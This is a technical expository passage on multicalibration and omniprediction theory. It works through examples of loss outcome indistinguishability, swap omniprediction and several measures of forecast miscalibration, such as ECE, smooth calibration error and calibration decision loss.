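**When multicalibration is approximate.** Suppose each prediction equals the outcome frequency on its level set, which relabelling the predictions can achieve, and the absolute covariance of $c(x)$ and $y$ within level sets averages at most $\alpha$. Then $v\,|\mu_1-\mu|$ and $(1-v)\,|\mu_0-\mu|$ both equal the absolute covariance. If a small change in the action changes the loss by at most $L$ times that amount, replacing $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ with $\mu$ increases the loss by at most $2L$ times the absolute covariance. The predictor is therefore an omnipredictor with error $2\alpha L$. For weighted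 sums of functions in $\mathcal{C}$ whose absolute weights add up to at most $B$, the error is $2\alpha LB$ because covariance is linear.

With $\alpha=0.005$ and a single rule, the error is 0.01 for logistic loss, where $L=1$, and 0.02 for squared error with actions between 0 and 1, where $L=2$. The exponential loss $e^{(1-2y)t}$ gets steeper without limit, so no finite $L$ covers all actions. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues therefore limit the actions to between $-\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ and $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which adds at most $\varepsilon$ to the loss and gives $L=1/\varepsilon$. The total error is then $2\alpha/\varepsilon+\varepsilon$, which is at least 0.2 for every $\varepsilon$ when $\alpha=0.005$.

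Unlike calibrated multiaccuracy, multicalibration needs no extra tests for losses such as $(y-t)^4$, so the forecaster doesn't have to know which convex losses people will use. But the predictor must pass the tests on every sizeable level set, which takes more data and computation.

The proof treats each level set separately, so it still works when the benchmark rule, or even the loss, varies with the predicted value. This stronger guarantee is called swap omniprediction, and it is equivalent to multicalibration.

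**The same guarantee inside a group.** A clinic serving group H might have a better rule than treating everyone. To do almost as well as that rule, the predictor must be multicalibrated for the products of groups and rules, where each product equals the rule inside the group and 0 outside it. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues give decision trees as an example. If a predictor is multicalibrated for trees of depth five, then in any group that a tree of depth two can define, it does almost as well as any tree of depth three. The shortfall can be larger in smaller groups. For a group that makes up a tenth of the population, rules with values between 0 and 1, $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, it is at most 0.04.

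### Where the theorem stops

The population where illness depends on whether an odd number of three features is present shows two limits of multicalibration. The forecast of 1/2 for everyone has only one level set, so multicalibration requires no more of it than calibrated multiaccuracy does. The forecast is also exactly multicalibrated for all weighted sums of the features, even though it ignores the features that illness depends on.

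The first limit is that multicalibration does not imply loss OI, as Gopalan and colleagues point out, because this forecast fails loss OI under the loss $(y-t)^4$. The theorem guarantees that the forecast is at least as good a guide as the benchmark rule, but users can't tell from the forecasts alone how much better it is.

Convexity is the theorem's other limit. A rule that answers yes when at most one feature is present is right for everyone with one or two features, three quarters of the population, and wrong for the rest. No response to a constant forecast of 1/2 is right more than half the time. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because it is a threshold applied to a weighted sum, which puts it outside the class of weighted sums.

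Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues point out that one can move the threshold from the rule into the loss. The rule is then an ordinary weighted sum, but the loss is no longer convex. Smoothing the jump does not help. Let $t$ be the fraction of features present, and let $s(t)$ equal 1 up to $t=1/3$, fall linearly to 0 at $t=2/3$, and stay there. The loss $|y-s(t)|$ is Lipschitz, since its slope never exceeds 3. The benchmark rule that reports $t$ has average loss 1/4, but every response to the constant forecast has average loss 1/2.

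The proof fails at its first line because replacing the rule's varying actions with their average doubles the loss. The average action is $t=1/2$, where the loss is 1/2 for both outcomes. To serve such users, forecasters have to add tests on the value of the rule itself, such as the interval tests for Lipschitz losses. An interval test would detect that patients with exactly one feature always fall ill.

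### Low-degree multicalibration

Full multicalibration allows every function $h$ of the prediction. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* proposes a series of weaker conditions that allow only some of them. At degree $k$, the tests are

$$c(x)\,p(x)^j\quad\text{for } j=0,1,\dots,k-1.$$

Degree 1 is multiaccuracy, and each higher degree adds another power of the prediction. A smooth version lies between all of these and full multicalibration. It allows every $h$ that changes only gradually, so $h$ gives nearly the same weight to predictions of 0.30 and 0.31.

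Even degree 2 has useful consequences. Within a group, its extra test says that $p(x)\,(y-p(x))$ averages zero, so $\mathbb{E}[p\,p^*]=\mathbb{E}[p^2]$, where the averages are over the group. Therefore

$$0\le\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*-p)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}[p\,p^*]+\mathbb{E}\big[p^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(p^*)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[p^2\big].$$

Multiaccuracy ensures that $p$ and $p^*$ have the same average in the group, so the forecasts vary no more than the true risks do. The paper describes this as protection against overconfidence. If everyone in a group has the same true risk, they must all receive the same forecast. Nobody could check the inequality directly, but it follows from conditions that anyone can test using forecasts and outcomes.

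In group H of the earlier example, the forecasts have a variance of 0.04, while the true rates have a variance of 0.01. The forecast is overconfident there, and the degree-2 test detects this by giving an average product of −0.01. In G, the forecasts vary less than the true rates, and the same test gives +0.01.

It also follows that forecasts and outcomes never have a negative covariance within a group. This rules out the error seen in the four-type population, where the least-squares forecast ranked patients without the first feature in the wrong order. Degree 2 also ensures that the predictor's squared error is no higher than that of the best benchmark rule.

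Passing the degree-2 tests is not enough for threshold decisions, though. Suppose a third of a group receives each of the forecasts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the actual rates are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which sum to zero both before and after multiplying each by its forecast, so the forecasts pass both tests for the group. At $c=0.25$, the threshold rule leaves the third with forecast 0.2 untreated and has an average loss of 0.267. Treating everyone would give an average loss of 0.25.

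This forecast satisfies degree 2 but is not calibrated, while the forecast for G and H is calibrated and multiaccurate but fails degree 2, so neither calibrated multiaccuracy nor degree 2 implies the other. Calibrated multiaccuracy protects people who apply their own thresholds to the whole population. Degree 2 is more useful for comparing the spread or ranking of risks within groups. Degree 2 also takes less data than full multicalibration.

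### Many groups and many losses at once

Users often differ in both their losses and the people they care about. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, give the example of a hospital where doctors in intensive care, staff who plan discharges, and actuaries all use predicted risks, each for their own patients. They call $p$ a *panpredictor* if, for every loss $\ell$ in a family, every group $g$ in a collection and every benchmark rule $r$ in a class,

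$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,k_\ell(p(x)))\mid g\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(y,r(x))\mid g\big]+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\Pr[g]}}.$$

Here $\Pr[g]$ is the group's share of the population. This reduces to omniprediction when the only group is the whole population, and to multi-group learning when there is only one loss.

The multicalibration theorem gives such a guarantee for convex losses. Balakrishnan and colleagues extend the guarantee to any loss with *bounded variation*, meaning that as the action moves from 0 to 1, the loss's rises and falls add up to less than a fixed limit. The loss can have jumps and need not be convex, so the guarantee also covers a scaled-down version of the smoothed threshold loss, for which multicalibration was not enough.

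Their condition, *step calibration*, requires the residual to average nearly zero within each group over every set of the form

$$\{x:\ p(x)\le v \text{ and } r(x)\le w\}.$$

Multicalibration is defined over people with the same prediction, while step calibration is defined over everyone whose prediction is at most $v$. Step calibration with $v=c$ covers the right set in the treatment problem, because the untreated patients, on whom real and simulated losses can differ, are those with $p(x)\le c$. For other losses, Balakrishnan and colleagues show that a function of bounded variation is close to a weighted sum of such steps.

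The rest of the proof repeats the argument for calibrated multiaccuracy within each group. Steps in $p(x)$ ensure that the best responses have nearly the same loss on real and simulated outcomes, and steps in $r(x)$ do the same for the benchmark rules. The predictors in both earlier counterexamples to weaker conditions fail multicalibration. Within H, the members with forecasts up to 0.3 contribute an average residual of 0.05, which is too large for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.035. In the three-feature population, patients with at most one feature make up half the population and fall ill at a rate of 3/4, so the average residual for the constant forecast is 1/8.

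Errors at neighbouring predictions can cancel under step calibration. Suppose a forecast takes 100 equally common values and is alternately 0.05 too low and 0.05 too high from one value to the next. Its ECE is 0.05, but the residuals below any cut-off contribute at most 0.0005, in absolute value, to the average over all cases. Step calibration is therefore much easier to achieve than calibration at every prediction.

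Step calibration also limits errors in small groups more tightly than a fixed tolerance on the average product does. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, step calibration with $\varepsilon=0.005$ allows the average forecast to be wrong by 5 percentage points, while multiaccuracy with the same tolerance allows 50. The difference arises because step calibration's allowed error grows only with the inverse square root of the group's share of the population, just as the error of an estimate depends on sample size. The guarantee for decisions is looser. For a general loss, the published proof multiplies the tolerance by about 20, which in a group this small would allow an excess loss of about 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. For treatment decisions compared with yes/no rules, the tests apply directly and the factor is at most 2.

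## Which of these conditions are necessary

Calibration and multiaccuracy together make a forecast useful for many decisions, but a forecast can be useful without either. The conditions it must satisfy depend on what its users want.

| What users want | Name | What the forecast must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| To do about as well as the best benchmark rule | Omniprediction | Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy; even the overall average can be wrong |
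| To know as well, from the forecasts alone, how much better than each rule they will do | Loss OI | Multiaccuracy and a weak form of calibration |
| To do about as well even when the rule may change with the prediction | Swap omniprediction | Multicalibration |

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, called it a "glaring question" whether omniprediction requires multicalibration. They proved that swap omniprediction does, and their results suggested that ordinary omniprediction does not. Whether ordinary omniprediction requires something weaker, such as calibration, remained open until October 2026, when Casacuberta and colleagues settled the question in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, where they also proved the result for loss OI.

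### An omnipredictor can have the wrong average

Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if we move some of an omnipredictor $q$'s predictions towards the true probabilities, each by any amount without overshooting, the new predictor $r$ is still an omnipredictor with the same error. This is because the change can't raise anyone's expected loss on any case.

In the treatment problem, a user makes the wrong decision about a patient only if the treatment cost lies between the forecast and the true risk. Moving the forecast towards the true risk narrows that interval, so it may correct wrong decisions but can't create new ones.

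For a general loss, let $L(s,a)=\ell(0,a)+s\,\partial\ell(a)$ be the expected loss of action $a$ when the probability is $s$. Consider a case with $q<r\le p^*$, and let $a$ and $b$ be the best responses to $q$ and $r$. The difference

$$D(s)=L(s,a)-L(s,b)$$

is a straight line in $s$. It is at most 0 at $s=q$, where $a$ is the best action, and at least 0 at $s=r$, where $b$ is. The line therefore does not slope downwards, so $D(p^*)\ge 0$, and $b$ is at least as good as $a$ at the true probability. The same argument works in reverse when the forecast is too high.

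Suppose an omnipredictor's predictions are on average $\alpha$ away from the true probabilities. Either the predictions that are too high or the ones that are too low account for at least half of this distance. If we keep those and replace the others with the true probabilities, the result is still an omnipredictor. But its remaining errors all have the same sign, so its average prediction is wrong by at least $\alpha/2$.

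In the population where patients fall ill exactly when an odd number of three features is present, a forecast of 1/2 for everyone is exactly multicalibrated for the single features, so it is an omnipredictor for convex losses. Raising the forecast to 1 for the patients who will fall ill, and leaving it at 1/2 for the others, brings the average forecast to 3/4, although only half the patients fall ill. The average forecast is also 25 percentage points too high in every single-feature group. The ECE is 1/4, because nobody with a forecast of 1/2 falls ill.

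No user does worse with the new forecast. Users with a treatment cost $c$ below 1/2 still treat everyone. Users with higher costs used to treat nobody, for an average loss of 1/2, and now treat exactly the patients who will fall ill, for an average loss of $c/2$. No rule based on a single feature does better here than treating everyone or treating nobody, so acting on the forecast is at least as good as following any such rule.

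**The general theorem.** Casacuberta and colleagues extend the example to any class $\mathcal{C}$ for which some yes/no function $f$ is very hard to predict:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,\big(f(x)-\tfrac12\big)\big]\Big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}.$$

If $f$ is 1 for half the population, this means no yes/no rule in $\mathcal{C}$ agrees with $f$ on more than a fraction $1/2+2\varepsilon$ of cases. When $f$ determines the outcomes, a forecast of 1/2 for everyone is multicalibrated with tolerance $\varepsilon$ but is off by 1/2 in every case. Correcting this forecast in one direction gives an omnipredictor for convex Lipschitz losses. Its error as an omnipredictor is a constant times $\varepsilon$, but its average forecast is wrong by at least 1/4. If the assumption also holds for thresholds applied to the rules in $\mathcal{C}$, the theorem covers all losses of bounded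 variation.

A counting argument shows that such an $f$ exists if the population is spread over enough different cases and every function in $\mathcal{C}$ has a short description. Showing that such an $f$ can also be evaluated efficiently requires unproven assumptions, similar to those that Nisan and Wigderson used in 1994 to construct pseudorandom generators and weaker than those behind cryptography. $\mathcal{C}$ must still be limited in some way, because if it contained every function of the features, an exact omnipredictor for squared error would have to equal $p^*$.

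The example is artificial, because anyone who could compute this forecast would know who will fall ill and could publish the truth instead. But it shows that there are more omnipredictors than calibrated and multiaccurate predictors. Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that algorithms which reach omniprediction through loss OI may therefore be less efficient than they could be.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) had already shown that a small ECE is unnecessary, though only for users who compare a forecast with the constant base rate. It starts with a forecast of 1/2 every day for a sequence in which it rains on half the days, then moves each forecast towards that day's outcome by a different amount, at most 0.001. Every forecast value now occurs only once, so the ECE jumps from 0 to nearly 1/2, yet no user does worse. The average forecast stays within 0.001 of the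 base rate, so the example left open whether an omnipredictor has to get the average right.

### Loss OI requires both parts

Gopalan and colleagues showed that loss OI follows from calibration and multiaccuracy. The converse uses a *neutral action*, one whose loss is the same whether the outcome is yes or no, so $\partial\ell(t)=0$. Treating a patient is neutral because the loss is $c$ in either case. Reporting 1/2 is neutral under squared error because the loss is always 1/4.

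**The proof.** For any way of choosing actions, let $\Delta$ be its average loss on real outcomes minus its average loss on simulated ones. Write $\Delta_p$ for best responses to the forecast and $\Delta_c$ for a benchmark rule $c(x)$. Loss OI with error $\alpha$ means that

$$|\Delta_c-\Delta_p|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } c\in\mathcal{C}.$$

Suppose $\mathcal{C}$ contains the rule that always takes the neutral action. For that rule $\Delta_c=0$, since outcomes don't affect its loss, and so $|\Delta_p|\le\alpha$. For every other rule,

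$$|\Delta_c|\le|\Delta_c-\Delta_p|+|\Delta_p|\le 2\alpha.$$

The bound on $\Delta_p$ is decision OI, the calibration part, and the bound on $\Delta_c$ is hypothesis OI, the multiaccuracy part. The published theorem assumes that $\mathcal{C}$ contains every constant action, but this step needs only the neutral action.

The forecast of 1/2 or 1 in the three-feature population shows why the neutral action matters. At a treatment cost of 0.6, the average losses are as follows.

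| Policy | Simulated outcomes | Real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best response (treat patients with a forecast of 1) | 0.55 | 0.3 |
| Treat nobody | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Treat everyone | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The best response's predicted advantage over treating nobody is 0.2, which is exactly right because the predictor overestimates both losses by 0.25. Its predicted advantage over treating everyone is 0.05, but the real one is 0.3.

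Some losses have no neutral action. For example, if a treatment prevents only half the harm, the loss depends on the outcome whether or not the patient is treated. Casacuberta and colleagues subtract a multiple of $y$ from the loss, which changes neither the best decision nor the difference in loss between two policies. Here that multiple is $y/2$, the harm that treatment can't prevent. Treating then becomes neutral, and the theorem applies to the preventable harm.

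**Which form of calibration.** Loss OI does not require a small ECE. For each loss in the family, it requires

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\partial\ell\big(k_\ell(p(x))\big)\,(y-p(x))\big]\Big|\le\alpha,$$

which is a single test on the predictions. At treatment cost $c$, the test is 1 for predictions up to $c$ and 0 above. Under squared error it is $1-2p(x)$.

The least-squares forecast for the four-type population passes the squared-error test exactly, despite its large ECE. It is also multiaccurate, so it satisfies loss OI for squared error against every weighted sum of the group tests. For example, it correctly implies that its squared error will be 0.031 lower than the error from predicting 3/8 for everyone. But it fails loss OI for the treatment problem at a cost of 0.25.

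A richer family of losses requires more tests, but still not all of them. The line $D(s)$ has slope $\partial\ell(a)-\partial\ell(b)$, which is never negative, so $\partial\ell(k_\ell(v))$ never increases as the prediction $v$ goes up. Any function with this property is a mixture of constants and steps that each drop at a single cut-off. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) calls the resulting condition *proper calibration* and compares it with tests that equal +1 below a cut-off and −1 above it. Over all losses with values between −1 and 1, the largest decision OI error is between one and two times the largest error on these threshold tests.

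For example, the forecast with errors of 0.05 that alternate in sign over 100 values has an error of at most 0.001 on every threshold test. Its decision OI error is therefore at most 0.002 for any of these losses, although its ECE is 0.05. Casacuberta and colleagues point out that the finding that calibrated multiaccuracy can require more data than omniprediction also depends on measuring calibration by the ECE.

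The multiaccuracy part applies to the functions $\partial\ell(c(x))$. In the treatment problem, these functions mark the patients whom a benchmark rule leaves untreated. Suppose loss OI holds with $\alpha=0.005$, and one of the rules leaves a tenth of the population untreated. The average forecast for that group can then be wrong by at most 10 percentage points, because the group's share of the population times the error can't exceed 0.01.

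### Swap omniprediction requires multicalibration

Suppose a hospital sends patients with low forecasts to a general practitioner and patients with high forecasts to a specialist. The two doctors may weigh errors differently, and each may know a simple rule that works well for their own patients. Ordinary omniprediction compares the forecast with one rule for the whole population, so it doesn't guarantee that either doctor would do as well by following the forecast as by using their own rule.

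Swap omniprediction allows a separate loss $\ell_v$ and a separate rule for each prediction $v$. A predictor satisfies it with error $\varepsilon$ if, for every choice of the losses,

$$\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_v(y,k_{\ell_v}(v))\mid p(x)=v\big]\Big]\le\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\min_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_v(y,c(x))\mid p(x)=v\big]\Big]+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_v$ averages over the predictions. Multicalibration implies this for convex losses, by the level-set proof given earlier.

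**The converse.** Suppose a predictor is not multicalibrated. On the level set with prediction $v$, let $c_v$ be the test that correlates most with the residual, with its sign chosen to make the correlation positive:

$$a_v=\mathbb{E}\big[c_v(x)\,(y-v)\mid p(x)=v\big]\ge 0.$$

Replace the prediction $v$ with $v+a_vc_v(x)$. Since $c_v(x)^2\le1$, the average squared error on the level set falls by

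$$2a_v^2-a_v^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[c_v(x)^2\mid p(x)=v\big]\ge a_v^2.$$

If $a_v$ averages $\alpha$ over the predictions, the total reduction is at least $\alpha^2$, because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. The new rule is a weighted sum of the constant and $c_v$, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 2. So if the predictor's squared error is at most $\varepsilon$ higher than that of any such rule, $\alpha$ is at most $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

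This proof uses only squared error, but it establishes multicalibration, which gives the swap guarantee for every convex loss that satisfies mild limits on size and steepness. So if using a different simple rule for each predicted value can't reduce a predictor's squared error, the predictor has the swap guarantee for all those other losses too. Ordinary squared-error minimisation, which compares the predictor with a single rule, doesn't imply this.

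Gopalan, Kim and Reingold give an example with two features. The four types are equally common, and the forecast depends only on the second feature.

| Forecast | True risk without the first feature | True risk with the first feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 7/8 | 1 | 3/4 |

The forecast is exactly calibrated and exactly multiaccurate for the single features, so it satisfies loss OI for squared error. But the first feature raises the risk at one forecast and lowers it at the other. A rule that adjusts for the first feature in opposite directions at the two forecasts recovers the true risks and reduces the squared error by 1/64, which equals $\alpha^2$ because $a_v=1/8$ on both level sets. A doctor who sees only patients with a forecast of 1/8, and whose treatment cost is 0.2, should also use the first feature. A doctor who follows the forecast treats nobody and has an average loss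 of 0.125, while treating only the patients who have the feature reduces the average loss to 0.1.

The converse lets the test change with the prediction, whereas the usual definition of multicalibration uses the same test throughout. Rounding the predictions to a grid turns the usual condition into this stronger condition, but the generic bound is poor. Starting from a tolerance of 0.001 with a grid of width 0.1, it guarantees a tolerance of only 0.3. The original multicalibration algorithm achieves the stronger condition directly.

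This example shows that loss OI does not imply swap omniprediction. The converse also fails, since even a multicalibrated forecast can fail loss OI. To get both guarantees on each level set, a forecaster needs multicalibration for the functions $\partial\ell(c(x))$. For generalised linear models, multicalibration for $\mathcal{C}$ itself is enough.

### What users can check without knowing the truth

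Someone who has only the forecasts can calculate only simulated losses. To rely on these for every benchmark rule, they need a forecast that is multiaccurate and passes the calibration test for their loss. Someone who only wants to make good decisions does not strictly need either condition, but can't tell from the forecasts alone whether they are good. In the three-feature population, suppose the forecasts of 1/2 and 1 were swapped, so that the patients with a forecast of 1/2 all fell ill and the others never did. The numbers would look the same, but at a treatment cost of 0.6 a user who acted on them would have an average loss of 0.8, worse than either blanket policy.

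We can test a forecast for calibration and multiaccuracy using outcome data, without knowing $p^*$. But if the forecast fails these tests, the benchmark rules may or may not do better. Only someone who knows $p^*$ can argue that a miscalibrated forecast is harmless because it lies between an omnipredictor and $p^*$. Anyone else has to compare the forecast's average loss with that of the benchmark rules, for each loss function that matters to them.

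Checking whether a forecast predicts its own loss correctly is a weaker test than it looks. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, note that a forecast of 1/2 for everyone has a squared error of exactly 1/4 whatever the outcomes, so its estimate of its own loss is right even if everyone falls ill. In general, a forecast $p$ implies an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$, and the actual error differs from this by

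$$(y-p)^2-p(1-p)=(1-2p)\,(y-p).$$

If some function of the features and the forecast predicts this difference, the forecast is not multicalibrated. Gollakota and colleagues therefore suggest auditing a forecast by training an ordinary regression to predict the loss in each case and checking whether its predictions are more accurate than the forecast's own estimates.

The factor $1-2p$ is zero at $p=1/2$, so under squared error this audit can't detect mistakes there. It would miss the error in the forecast of 1/2 or 1 in the three-feature population. That forecast is 25 percentage points too high on average, but its estimate of its squared error is right for every patient. Gollakota and colleagues recommend repeating the audit with several losses whose factors are zero at different predictions.

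## Measuring miscalibration by what it costs decision-makers

Real predictors are only roughly calibrated, so users need a measure of how much they could lose by trusting a predictor. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), but tiny changes in the predictions can alter it greatly, and for many predictors no sample is large enough to estimate it. The alternatives differ in which users' losses they bound and in how much data is needed to estimate them.

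### Why the ECE is a poor guide

In the earlier rain example, moving each forecast by at most 0.001 raised the ECE from 0 to nearly 1/2. Two forecast values are enough for an increase this large. If half of all patients fall ill and every patient's forecast is 1/2, then lowering it to 0.499 for those who will stay well and raising it to 0.501 for those who will fall ill increases the ECE from 0 to 0.499.

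A common remedy is to divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins and round each forecast to the middle of its bin. With ten bins, 0.5 is a boundary, so the two forecasts become 0.45 and 0.55 and the binned ECE is 0.45. With eleven bins, both forecasts become 0.5 and the binned ECE is 0. Gopalan and Hu point out that the result keeps switching like this between even and odd numbers of bins.

The ECE can't be reliably estimated from a sample when forecasts are continuous. Take a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample, practically no two patients have exactly the same forecast, so every level set contains one patient, whose outcome is 0 or 1. The ECE calculated from the sample is then the average of $|y-p(x)|$, which is about 0.48 even with a million patients. A different formula doesn't help, because distinguishing this model from one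 whose forecasts completely determine the outcomes requires seeing the same forecast more than once. With $N$ equally likely forecasts, the first repeat takes about $\sqrt N$ patients.

### Four other measures

The table gives the ECE and four alternatives for four forecasts. In the first three rows, half the patients fall ill. The last two columns are for the treatment problem, at whichever treatment cost gives the largest number.

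| Forecast | ECE | Smooth calibration error | Largest error on a threshold test | Largest saving from relabelling | Largest excess loss over a blanket policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split: 0.499 for the well, 0.501 for the ill | 0.499 | 0.0005 | 0.499 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reversed: 0.501 for the well, 0.499 for the ill | 0.501 | 0.0005 | 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Alternating: 1,000 values from 0.499 to 0.501, in turn for the well and the ill | 0.5 | Under 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.25 | Under 0.001 |
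| Shifted: spread evenly from 0.05 to 1, always 0.05 too high | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |

The *smooth calibration error* uses only tests that change gradually with the prediction:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(p)=\max_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(p(x))\,(y-p(x))\big],\qquad |h(u)-h(v)|\le|u-v|,$$

where $h$ again takes values between −1 and 1. Such a test gives nearly the same weight to 0.499 and 0.501, so the errors of the split forecast cancel. Moving the predictions by some average amount changes this measure by at most twice that amount. Up to a constant factor, it equals the average distance that the predictions would have to move to become perfectly calibrated. The error in estimating it from $T$ cases shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$.

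But a small smooth calibration error does not protect users who apply a sharp threshold. With the reversed forecast, a user whose treatment cost is 0.5 treats exactly the patients who would have stayed well. The average loss is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for treating everyone or no one. Users can protect themselves by adding noise to the forecast. If this user adds a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to each forecast before comparing it with 0.5, the average loss falls to 0.505. Gopalan and Hu report that when the smooth calibration error is $\varepsilon$, adding suitable noise limits users' regret to the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

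Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, started from the decisions. Their *calibration decision loss*, or CDL, is the most that any user could save if someone replaced each prediction $v$ with the outcome frequency $f(v)$ in its level set:

$$\mathrm{CDL}(p)=\max_{\ell}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(y,k_\ell(p(x))\big)-\ell\big(y,k_\ell(f(p(x)))\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is over all losses with values between 0 and 1, with any number of actions. A small CDL therefore means that anyone with such a loss who acts as if the forecast were correct loses little from its miscalibration.

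In the treatment problem, a user whose cost $c$ lies between $v$ and $f(v)$ loses $|f(v)-c|$ per person, which relabelling would save. In Hu and Wu's example, the forecast chance of rain is 0.4 on half the days and 0.6 on the rest, but it rains on 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. The ECE is 0.2, but a user with $c = 0.5$ loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 0.5 as the true frequency. A user with $c$ just below 0.4 loses the most, an average of 0.1 per day. For any forecast, the CDL is between one and two times the largest saving in the treatment problem.

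Hu and Wu prove that

$$\mathrm{ECE}^2\le\mathrm{CDL}\le 2\,\mathrm{ECE}.$$

The lower bound comes from squared error, which relabelling reduces by the average squared gap between prediction and frequency. Both bounds are essentially tight. If everyone gets a forecast of 1/2 and the actual rate is 0.55, the CDL is 0.1, twice the ECE. The shifted forecast has the same ECE of 0.05, but its CDL is at most 0.0026, because only about 5 percent of its forecasts are close enough to any one threshold to cause a wrong decision, and the average loss per wrong decision is 0.025.

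The CDL has the ECE's other defects. It jumps when predictions move slightly, and we can't estimate it from a sample of continuous forecasts. It also counts missed opportunities as losses. No user does worse with the split forecast than with a forecast of 1/2 for everyone, but the split forecast's CDL is at least 0.25 because a user who knew the actual outcome rates behind 0.499 and 0.501 could treat exactly the right patients.

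*U-calibration*, which Kleinberg and colleagues introduced, does not count such opportunities. It measures the most that users who trust the forecast can lose, over all bounded losses, compared with trusting a constant forecast of the base rate. If a forecast has no U-calibration error, as with the split forecast, these users do at least as well as they would by taking the best single action every time. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a low squared error does not ensure this, because a forecaster who optimises one score can still leave users with other losses with high regret. Apart from the scale of the losses, U-calibration error is the informativeness gap of the constant forecast over $p$, so estimating it to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases. But a forecast with no U-calibration error can still be badly miscalibrated, as in Hu and Wu's example, where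 the forecast is 1/4 before every dry day and 3/4 before every rainy one.

*Proper calibration*, which uses the threshold tests described earlier, ensures that users can predict their own average loss. Okoroafor and colleagues prove that it limits both the U-calibration error and the smooth calibration error. They also show that it neither implies a small CDL nor follows from one.

The shifted forecast has a small CDL, but a user who treats nobody will expect 5 percentage points more illness than actually occurs. The alternating forecast has a very small proper calibration error, so users get almost exactly the losses they expect. But its CDL is at least 0.25, because a user who relabelled every other value as 0 and the rest as 1 would make no mistakes. That user would have to know the outcomes at 1,000 values that differ only in the sixth decimal place. It seems unreasonable to count this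 against the forecast, since nobody could have discovered the relabelling.

### Protecting decisions with a measure that samples can estimate

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, November 2025) limits the CDL to a chosen family of relabellings. Each relabelling has a set of predictions that it moves above 1/2, and the number of cases needed for estimation depends on how varied these sets are. The standard measure of their variety is the *VC dimension* $d$, the largest number of predictions that the sets can separate in every possible way. About $d/\varepsilon^2$ cases are enough to estimate the restricted CDL to within $\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. Even distinguishing perfect calibration from a restricted CDL above 1/8 takes at least on the order of $\sqrt d$ cases.

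If the relabellings must be increasing, meaning a higher forecast never gets a lower label, each set contains all forecasts above some cut-off, so $d=1$ and estimation is easy. Estimation remains feasible when each set consists of a few intervals.

Gradual relabellings make estimation impossible. They can move slightly above and below 1/2 often enough to separate any number of closely spaced predictions in any pattern, and a user with a threshold of 1/2 changes their decision at each crossing. Gradual tests don't cause this problem, so we can estimate the smooth calibration error. If the losses also change gradually with the prediction, estimation is possible with gradual relabellings too.

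Restricting relabellings to increasing ones also has a practical advantage, because a single increasing relabelling is best for every loss. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which practitioners have long used for recalibration, finds it. Suppose forecasts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 are equally common and have outcome frequencies of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The two middle frequencies are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges those groups, and the new labels are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues prove that with enough data, no increasing relabelling does noticeably better than the algorithm's for any bounded loss. However, a user with a threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 would do better with the middle groups kept separate, and a measure limited to increasing relabellings would not detect this.

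In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) wanted a measure that protects against every relabelling. They first prove that if users respond to the exact forecast, no such measure can be estimated from a sample. The measure must be at least as large as the regret on every population, and a sample is itself a small population. If a model's forecasts lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and each appears only once in the sample, relabelling each forecast with its outcome removes the whole squared error, which is at least 1/9. The measure is therefore at least 1/9 on samples of every size, even when the model is perfectly calibrated.

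The solution is to have users round the forecast to a grid before they choose an action, which many would do anyway. The rounding is random but correct on average. On a grid of quarters, for example, 0.33 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.68 and 0.5 with probability 0.32. The new measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss* or SCDL, is roughly the CDL of the rounded forecast, ignoring errors smaller than the grid width. The grid width $1/m$ is set to roughly the measured error. If the SCDL is at most 0.02, for example, users round to multiples of 1/64. No other way of turning the rounded forecasts into actions can then reduce their loss by more than 0.08, on losses between 0 and 1.

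The table shows how the error in estimating each measure shrinks with the number of cases $T$ when the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

| Measure | Relabellings it protects against | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | All, for users who respond to the exact forecast | Does not shrink |
| Proper calibration | Increasing ones | $T^{-1/2}$ |
| Square root of the smooth calibration error | All, for users who blur the forecast | $T^{-1/4}$ |
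| Binned ECE | All, for users who round | $T^{-1/3}$ |
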